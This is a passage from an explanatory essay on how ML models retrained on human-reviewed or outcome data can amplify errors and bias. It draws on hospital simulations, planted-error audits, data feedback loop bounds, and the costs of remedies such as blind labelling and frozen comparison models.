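| Same update, with places reserved for patients without lab results | 38.1% | 18.7% |

The update caught more patients overall but nearly stopped catching those who had not yet had tests. It had learned that doctors order fewer tests for healthier people. Its risk estimates for untested patients were better calibrated than before, so a calibration check would not have revealed the problem. The same thing happened at a second hospital, where the update caught 4.9% of untested patients and ordinary retraining caught 22.6%.

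Compatibility training raised the share only from 4.2% to 11.3%. Reserving places on the list worked much better and barely reduced overall performance, although the share for untested Black patients stayed slightly below its level after ordinary retraining. The operator of a review pipeline could similarly set a separate threshold for each type of item, but would first have to know which types the update had affected.

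Reviewers usually can't tell how or why an update has changed a system's behaviour, a problem Hatherley calls update opacity. It can also affect a doctor who works at two hospitals that update the same system separately, because identical patients may get different diagnoses. Hatherley finds significant limits or risks in each of three possible remedies: explanations that compare the old and new versions, regular reports on the model, and compatible updates.

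### Planted errors and blind reading

An operator can measure the catch rate by planting known errors among the real outputs, as Anthropic did with its testers and Evans and colleagues did in the screening clinic. Suppose the operator in the opening example plants 100 errors after the model has improved. Reviewers catch 50 of them and correct 100 real errors that week. Dividing 100 by the catch rate of 50% gives 200 real errors, the true number in the example. With 100 planted errors, the measured catch rate could be off by about 10 percentage points either way, so the estimate could range from roughly 170 to 250.

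If the planted errors are easier to spot than real ones, the estimated catch rate will be too high. Before the outputs go out, someone also has to remove the planted errors that reviewers missed.

Planting errors might also make reviewers more careful, but the evidence for this comes from visual search. In *Low target prevalence is a stubborn source of errors in visual search tasks* (2007), Wolfe and colleagues tried several ways to stop people from missing rare targets, and most failed. Short practice periods with frequent targets and full feedback worked, and the benefit lasted when targets became rare again. The practice made people more willing to report a target but no better at telling targets from harmless objects, so in a review pipeline it would probably also lead to more needless changes. Levy and colleagues suggest telling annotators whenever they accept a planted error, but have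 not tested this.

In a blind second reading, another person judges the item without seeing the model's output or the first reviewer's decision. This tests reviewers on real errors but takes far more work. If 2% of outputs are wrong, the second reader has to check about 5,000 outputs, half of the week's volume in the example, to encounter 100 errors. The second reader makes mistakes too, and even experts often disagree, as they did over the injury codes.

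A cheaper version has the same reviewer answer before seeing the model's suggestion. *Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested this with 19 veterinary radiologists reading X-rays. Those who had to record an answer first were less likely to agree with the AI afterwards, whether it was right or wrong. Answering first would therefore help reviewers catch more of the model's errors but also lead them to reject more of its correct outputs. It did not make the X-ray task take longer, but where reviewers only glance at a finished draft, it could use up most of the time the model saves.

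## What happens when the model shapes the corrections it learns from

A pipeline that learns from review stores any error the reviewer misses as a confirmed answer and trains on it. Suppose reviewers check 10,000 outputs, of which 1,000 are wrong, and catch 60% of the errors. The other 400 become wrong labels that agree with the model. The operator would see 600 corrections and conclude that the model was 94% accurate, when it was 90% accurate. A new version that reproduced every label would score 100% against those labels but get 4% of the items wrong.

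The effect on the review rate depends on which errors reviewers miss. If they miss 40% at random, 60% of the labels are right for each type of item that the model used to get wrong. The next version will probably learn the right answer, but with only about 60% confidence, so the gate will keep sending those items to people. If reviewers instead always miss the same 400 errors, perhaps because the evidence is on a page they never open, every label for those items is wrong. The next version then becomes confident in the wrong answers, so the gate accepts similar items without review and the review rate falls.

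A gate also leaves gaps in the labels because people label only the items they review, so a confident mistake never gets corrected. This is called the selective-labels problem. A model that files every credit note as an invoice with 99% confidence could receive thousands of corrections on other documents and still misfile credit notes. If the operator also trains on accepted outputs, as Miao and colleagues did with their wildlife model, each misfiled credit note becomes another example of an invoice.

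*Hidden Risks of Machine Learning Applied to Healthcare* (Adam, Chang and colleagues, 2020) recounts an extreme example from policing. Ensign and colleagues modelled a system that sends patrols to each area in proportion to the crimes discovered there. In their model, an area with even slightly more crime eventually gets all the patrols, leaving nobody to discover crime elsewhere.

### Whether people improve on the model's output

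*A Dynamic Model of Performative Human-ML Collaboration* (Sühr, Samadi and Farronato, 2024) describes the loop with a curve that shows how good people's decisions are, on average, with the help of a model of a given quality. If each new version learns to reproduce those decisions exactly, it matches the quality people reached with the previous version. For example, people might reach 85% with an 80% model, then 88% with the 85% model trained on their decisions. If people make the output worse, each version is worse than the last.

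Under these assumptions, the process stops where people neither raise nor lower quality, and quality at that point may be well below the best possible. A company that only compares the model with people's decisions cannot tell improvement from decline, because the model matches the decisions equally well in both cases.

To estimate a real curve, Sühr and colleagues gave 1,408 people ten knapsack problems each. In a knapsack problem, people choose the most valuable set of items within a weight limit, and the researchers can calculate the best answer. Participants saw suggested solutions from models of varying quality and improved many of those suggestions. They sometimes submitted a worse solution than the one suggested, although they could easily have compared the two. Paying them for better solutions made no difference.

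From these results, Sühr and colleagues estimate that the loop would settle at about 92% of the maximum value. This extrapolation assumes that each version learns perfectly from the one before. The task also makes good review unusually easy, since anyone can add up the values of two solutions. A reviewer deciding whether a document is a credit note can't check the answer with arithmetic.

*Investigating label suggestions for opinion mining in German Covid-19 social media* (Beck, Lee and colleagues, 2021) tested a model that did learn from the people it advised. Twenty-one students labelled German tweets according to whether they supported, opposed or merely mentioned government measures against Covid-19, or were unrelated to them. Seven students saw no suggestions, and seven saw suggestions from a fixed model. The other seven used the same fixed model in the first round. In the second round,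 each of them had a personal copy that the researchers retrained after every ten labels.

| | Accuracy, round 1 | Accuracy, round 2 | Suggestions accepted, rounds 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No suggestions | 74% | 68% | – |
| Fixed model | 90% | 92% | 73%, 72% |
| Model updated in round 2 | 84% | 82% | 68%, 69% |

The students did not accept more suggestions over time, and Beck and colleagues did not find that updating generally amplified the model's biases. The group with the updated model was less accurate than the group with the fixed one, but most of the gap was already there in the first round, when both groups had the same model.

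This is only weak evidence that such loops are safe. The accuracy figures come from tweets that experts had labelled to train the model, so its suggestions for them were almost always right. On tweets it had not seen, the model was right 68% of the time. Each personal model also gained at most 70 new labels from the second round. Students varied widely in how many suggestions they accepted, and Beck and colleagues excluded one who had accepted almost all of them, spending less than a second on each. That was reasonable for a study of careful annotators, but a company may not notice a reviewer who works like that.

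### Simulations in which false alarms become labels

The 2020 study by Adam and colleagues uses records of 31,269 intensive-care patients at a Boston hospital to simulate many rounds of updating a model that predicts which patients will die. If the model wrongly predicts a death, doctors may replace treatment with palliative care, and the patient may die as a result. The record then seems to confirm the prediction, and the next version of the model learns from it. When the model wrongly predicted a death, the simulation changed the survivor's record to a death with a probability equal to the doctors' trust in the model.

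When doctors trusted the model completely, its false positive rate (the share of survivors it wrongly flagged) rose with each update. The AUC, or area under the curve, a common measure of accuracy, did not reveal this. It is the chance that a model ranks a random patient who died above a random survivor, and it stayed stable because the model still ranked patients in much the same order while flagging more and more of them. The researchers reset the threshold after every update to hold the false positive rate at its original level, but they had to use the corrupted records to do it. The damage was much smaller when doctors were more sceptical.

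The rise in the false positive rate also depended on how the model was updated. The rate rose most when the model took a single training step on only the newest records. Refitting the model on the past year's records was also among the worst methods, while keeping all the old records slowed the rise. This conflicts with the usual advice for distribution shift. An earlier study of the same hospital found that refitting on the past year's records worked best, because the model adapted quickly when the hospital changed its record system.

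With clean labels, a model updated every year did much better than one left unchanged since 1997, but with corrupted labels it did worse.

Complete trust is a very harsh assumption. About 10% of these patients died. If a model wrongly flags 20% of survivors and every flag is recorded as a death, the records would contain 18 false deaths for every 10 real ones, so nearly two-thirds of the recorded deaths would be false. In the opening example, where reviewers caught 60% of the errors, only 4% of the labels were wrong.

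Adam, Chang and colleagues (2022), in *Error Amplification When Updating Deployed Machine Learning Models*, repeated the simulation with the hospital records and added data on income and credit risk. They compared two models. The first wrongly flagged 20% of negative cases and had half of those errors corrected at random, while the second wrongly flagged 10% and had none corrected. Both began with about the same number of wrong labels, but the first deteriorated considerably less. Random correction fixed some errors of every kind, whereas the second model's stricter threshold removed only borderline errors. This supports the distinction between random and consistent misses in the opening example.

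Larger neural networks deteriorated faster than a simple model when the false positive rate started at 20%, because they could fit the wrong labels more closely. At 10%, size made no clear difference. Standard techniques that stop a network from fitting its training data too closely slowed the deterioration. Frequent small updates did more harm than a few large ones only when the researchers discarded old data.

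### Training on the model's own answers

*Data Feedback Loops* (Taori and Hashimoto, 2022) studies a model that trains on a mixture of new human labels and its own earlier answers. The experiment started with 50,000 labelled images, half of them of dogs, and added 5,000 in each of 90 rounds, for a total of 500,000. The model labelled half of the new images in one version and 80% in another.

Accuracy rose in both versions, by 2.4 points when the model labelled half and by 1.6 points when it labelled 80%. But the model also called too many images dogs, and this bias grew by 0.3 points in the first version and 0.8 points in the second. An operator who tracked only accuracy would have missed the growing bias, although it was small in this case.

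On another task, the bias grew much larger. In the selected categories of activity photographs, such as cooking, about 70% of the people were labelled female, but the first model predicted female 90% of the time. After 16 rounds, the model predicted female 97% of the time when it had labelled 80% of the new images, and 95% when it had labelled half. Predictions for mostly male activities also became more male.

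Taori and Hashimoto prove a condition under which the bias stays limited however many rounds follow. If people label m new items in each round and the model labels k, the total bias is at most

(m + k)/m × δ

where δ is the most bias that one round of training adds to what is already in the data. The formula requires δ not to grow as the dataset does. If the model labels 80% of new items, the limit is 5δ, and if it labels half, the limit is 2δ. In the activity photographs, δ was about 20 points, so even the lower limit allowed the model to predict female every time.

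A model keeps δ small if its answers occur in the same proportions as the labels it learned from. Suppose two-thirds of the people in a set of indistinguishable photographs are nurses and one-third are doctors. A model that always gives the more likely answer will label them all as nurses, and the next version will learn from data with too many "nurse" labels. A model that answers "nurse" at random two-thirds of the time keeps the proportions right, but random answers are unsuitable for a pipeline that sorts documents. A more practical solution is to leave the model's accepted answers out of the training data.

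The formula requires human labels for randomly selected items, and the model must not have influenced the labels. Corrections from a gated queue meet neither condition. If a pipeline accepts 8,000 outputs a week, trains on them, and has people independently label a random 200, the model supplies the other 7,800 labels. The multiplier is then 40, so a δ of one percentage point could grow into a bias of 40 points.

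### When acting on a prediction changes the outcome

A reviewer's decision doesn't change an invoice's correct category, but a patient's outcome can depend on what doctors do after seeing a prediction. Even an accurate record of that outcome can therefore mislead the next version of the model.

| What happens | What the record shows | What the next version learns |
|---|---|---|
| A reviewer accepts a wrong category | A wrong label that agrees with the model | To repeat the error with more confidence |
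| Doctors withdraw treatment after a false alarm, and the patient dies | A real death that agrees with the model | To predict too many deaths |
| Doctors act on a correct warning, and the patient recovers | A real recovery that seems to contradict the model | To underestimate the danger |

The simulations by Adam and colleagues cover false alarms that come true. Their results also apply to wrong labels that reviewers accept, because in both cases the record matches the model's error. Successful treatment has the opposite effect and needs different remedies.

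*Model updating after interventions paradoxically introduces bias* (Liley, Emerson and colleagues, 2021) analyses what happens when developers replace a risk score with a new one trained on records that the old score has influenced. Suppose certain patients have a 60% risk of emergency admission if untreated and a 20% risk if treated, and doctors treat everyone with a score above 50%. The first version of the score gives these patients 60%, so doctors treat them and only 20% are admitted. The second version, trained on those records, gives them 20%, so doctors stop treating them and 60% are admitted. The third version then returns to 60%.

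Liley and colleagues prove that repeatedly replacing a model can cause this kind of oscillation even if every version fits its data perfectly. In other cases the scores settle at values that correctly predict outcomes after the treatment they prompt, but this generally does not prevent as many admissions as possible. A better method of fitting the model can also appear to perform worse, so an organisation might reject the improvement.

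Vaid and colleagues estimated the size of such effects by simulating models on 130,000 intensive-care admissions at two American hospital systems. According to ACP Internist's *AI predictive models shown to be potentially unreliable over time* (2023), a model that predicts deaths lost 9% to 39% of its specificity after one retraining. Specificity is the share of survivors whom the model correctly leaves unflagged. If specificity had started at 80%, false alarms would have risen from 20 to between 27 and 51 per 100 survivors. This kind of feedback increases people's work if they check every alarm.

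One model can also corrupt the data for another. In the same simulations, a death-prediction model lost 8% to 15% of its specificity when trained on records from a period when doctors used a model that predicts kidney injury. University of Michigan's *What's the impact of predictive AI in the health care setting?* explains that preventing one complication can also prevent the death that would have followed. When the two models ran at the same time, each reduced the other's effective accuracy by 1% to 28%. The ranges are wide partly because Vaid and colleagues varied their assumptions about how often doctors followed predictions and how well treatment worked.

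In *Change in machine learning model performance upon retraining after deployment*, Colacci, Adam and colleagues based their assumptions on CHARTwatch, a system that has warned staff at St. Michael's Hospital in Toronto about deteriorating patients since 2020. They surveyed clinicians and checked patient charts for 100 consecutive alerts. Clinicians had expected 36 of the alerts, agreed with another 30 and disagreed with 34, so their trust was far from the complete trust assumed in the worst-case simulations. They were more likely to act on alerts they agreed with.

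Colacci and colleagues then simulated retraining. In the scenario closest to what they had observed, they assumed that an alert prevented a bad outcome for 10% of the patients who would otherwise have had one. Each retraining lowered the AUC by less than 2%, but the losses added up. This is the best available estimate for a working system, and it suggests that one careful retraining does little harm. But it comes from one hospital, and the retraining was simulated.

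*Real-World Integration of a Sepsis Deep Learning Technology Into Routine Clinical Care* also names these feedback loops as a significant challenge for updating Sepsis Watch, a model in clinical use that warns of sepsis. In *The early warning paradox*, Logan Ellis, Palmer and colleagues (2025) use data from King's College Hospital in London to show that existing warning systems can also distort tests of new models.

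### When the loop is stable without special measures

A large stock of old labels protects a model from new labelling errors if people made the old labels without seeing its output. Suppose a company has 100,000 such labels and adds 10,000 reviewed items, 400 of them wrongly labelled. Those errors make up only 0.4% of the combined labels. The Bureau of Labor Statistics had this advantage when it began automatic coding. However, old labels don't protect against errors on types of item that did not exist before, and they lose value when the rules change.

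The loop is also safer if the company finds out the right answer whatever the reviewer decides. A customer will probably complain about an invoice for the wrong amount, which gives the company a correction that the model didn't influence. But if staff block a payment that a model flags as fraud, they may never find out whether it was genuine.

Without either kind of protection, an operator has to rely on reviewers to improve the output overall and to avoid missing the same errors every time. The operator cannot tell from the number of corrections whether reviewers are doing this.

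### What the remedies cost

Dropping suspect cases from the training data takes no extra human time. In the 2022 simulations by Adam and colleagues, the most effective remedy on the hospital records was to discard every case the model had flagged. Only flagged cases could have corrupted records, so this removed all of them. The same rule would not work for a system that sorts documents into 80 categories, because any of its outputs might be wrong and the rule would discard everything. Even if reviewers had corrected 60% of the false alarms, the rule would discard those good labels too.

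In Toronto, Colacci and colleagues tested a narrower rule that removes from the data patients who triggered an alert but had no bad outcome, since the alert may have prevented one. This may reduce the bias, but some of those patients were never in danger, and removing them also removes evidence of false alarms.

Finding the individual wrong labels is harder. Adam and colleagues tried three automatic methods, and on the credit data none did better than chance at finding labels the model had corrupted. Reweighting the training cases to agree with a trusted set of labels worked better on the hospital records, but somebody has to produce the trusted set. Without contamination, reweighting slowed learning and gave worse results than doing nothing. A less demanding method adjusts the model's probabilities during training for the expected share of wrong labels. It helped on the hospital records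 but less on the income data, and the operator has to know that share.

The catch rate, the share of the model's errors that reviewers correct, can be estimated by having people label some items before they see the model's output. Adam and colleagues suggest recording clinicians' opinions before and after they see a prediction, for a random fraction of patients. In the invented pipeline from the first section, people spend 67 hours a week reviewing 2,000 of 10,000 items, or about two minutes per item. If labelling an item from scratch takes three minutes, doing so for 200 of the reviewed items adds about three hours a week. Suppose these blind labels differ from the model's output on 30% of the items, while reviewers who see the output change 18%. If the blind labels are right, the catch rate is 60%, though with a sample of 200 the true figure could be anywhere from about 50% to 75%.

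Reviewers also need to audit a sample of the outputs the gate accepted to find confident mistakes. Labelling 200 of the 8,000 accepted outputs from scratch would take ten hours a week. If 1% of the accepted outputs are wrong, the audit would find about two of the 80 errors, so it is much more useful for measuring how common confident mistakes are than for supplying corrections.

The operator can give each audited label a weight of 40, since it represents 40 accepted outputs. This corrects for the gate's selection on average, but each mistake by the auditor also counts 40 times. Together, the two samples add about 13 hours to the original 67, an increase of roughly a fifth.

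When treatment changes outcomes, the equivalent of a blind sample is a group of people for whom nobody calculates a score. Liley and colleagues point out that this gives unbiased data but denies the group any benefit from the score. In *Development and assessment of a machine learning tool for predicting emergency admission*, Liley, Bohner and colleagues (2024) suggest showing family doctors the higher of the old and new versions of Scotland's national score of emergency admission risk. A patient whose risk looks low only because doctors acted on the old score would still appear at high risk. This makes the scores slightly less accurate and would put more patients above any fixed threshold, giving doctors more work.

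Comparing the live model with a frozen copy takes little extra human time, but the comparison is unfair if ordinary corrections serve as the labels. Suppose the two models are each 90% accurate but err on different items, and reviewers see only the live model's output and catch 60% of its errors. Against the resulting labels, the live model would seem 94% accurate. The frozen copy would seem only 86% accurate, because it would be marked wrong on the 4% of items where it was right and reviewers missed the live model's error. Scoring both models on the blind labels avoids this.

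Successful treatment can also make an unchanged model look worse. In simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, measured performance dropped significantly when doctors acted on more of the predictions and their treatment worked, although the model's ability to predict had not changed. An operator might then retrain the model unnecessarily.

An organisation can also keep using the frozen model, which avoids contamination. In Scotland, a model trained once on 2014 data predicted admissions about as well in 2017 as in 2015. *Simulation of covariate and concept drift in machine learning hospital admission prediction*, however, found that an unchanged model was less accurate than retrained ones over six years of emergency visits. It used past records that the predictions could not have influenced. The unchanged model averaged 83.0% accuracy, compared with 85.9%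 for one retrained every six months. Retraining every three months did not improve accuracy further, so an operator could retrain twice a year and check a sample of the new labels in between.
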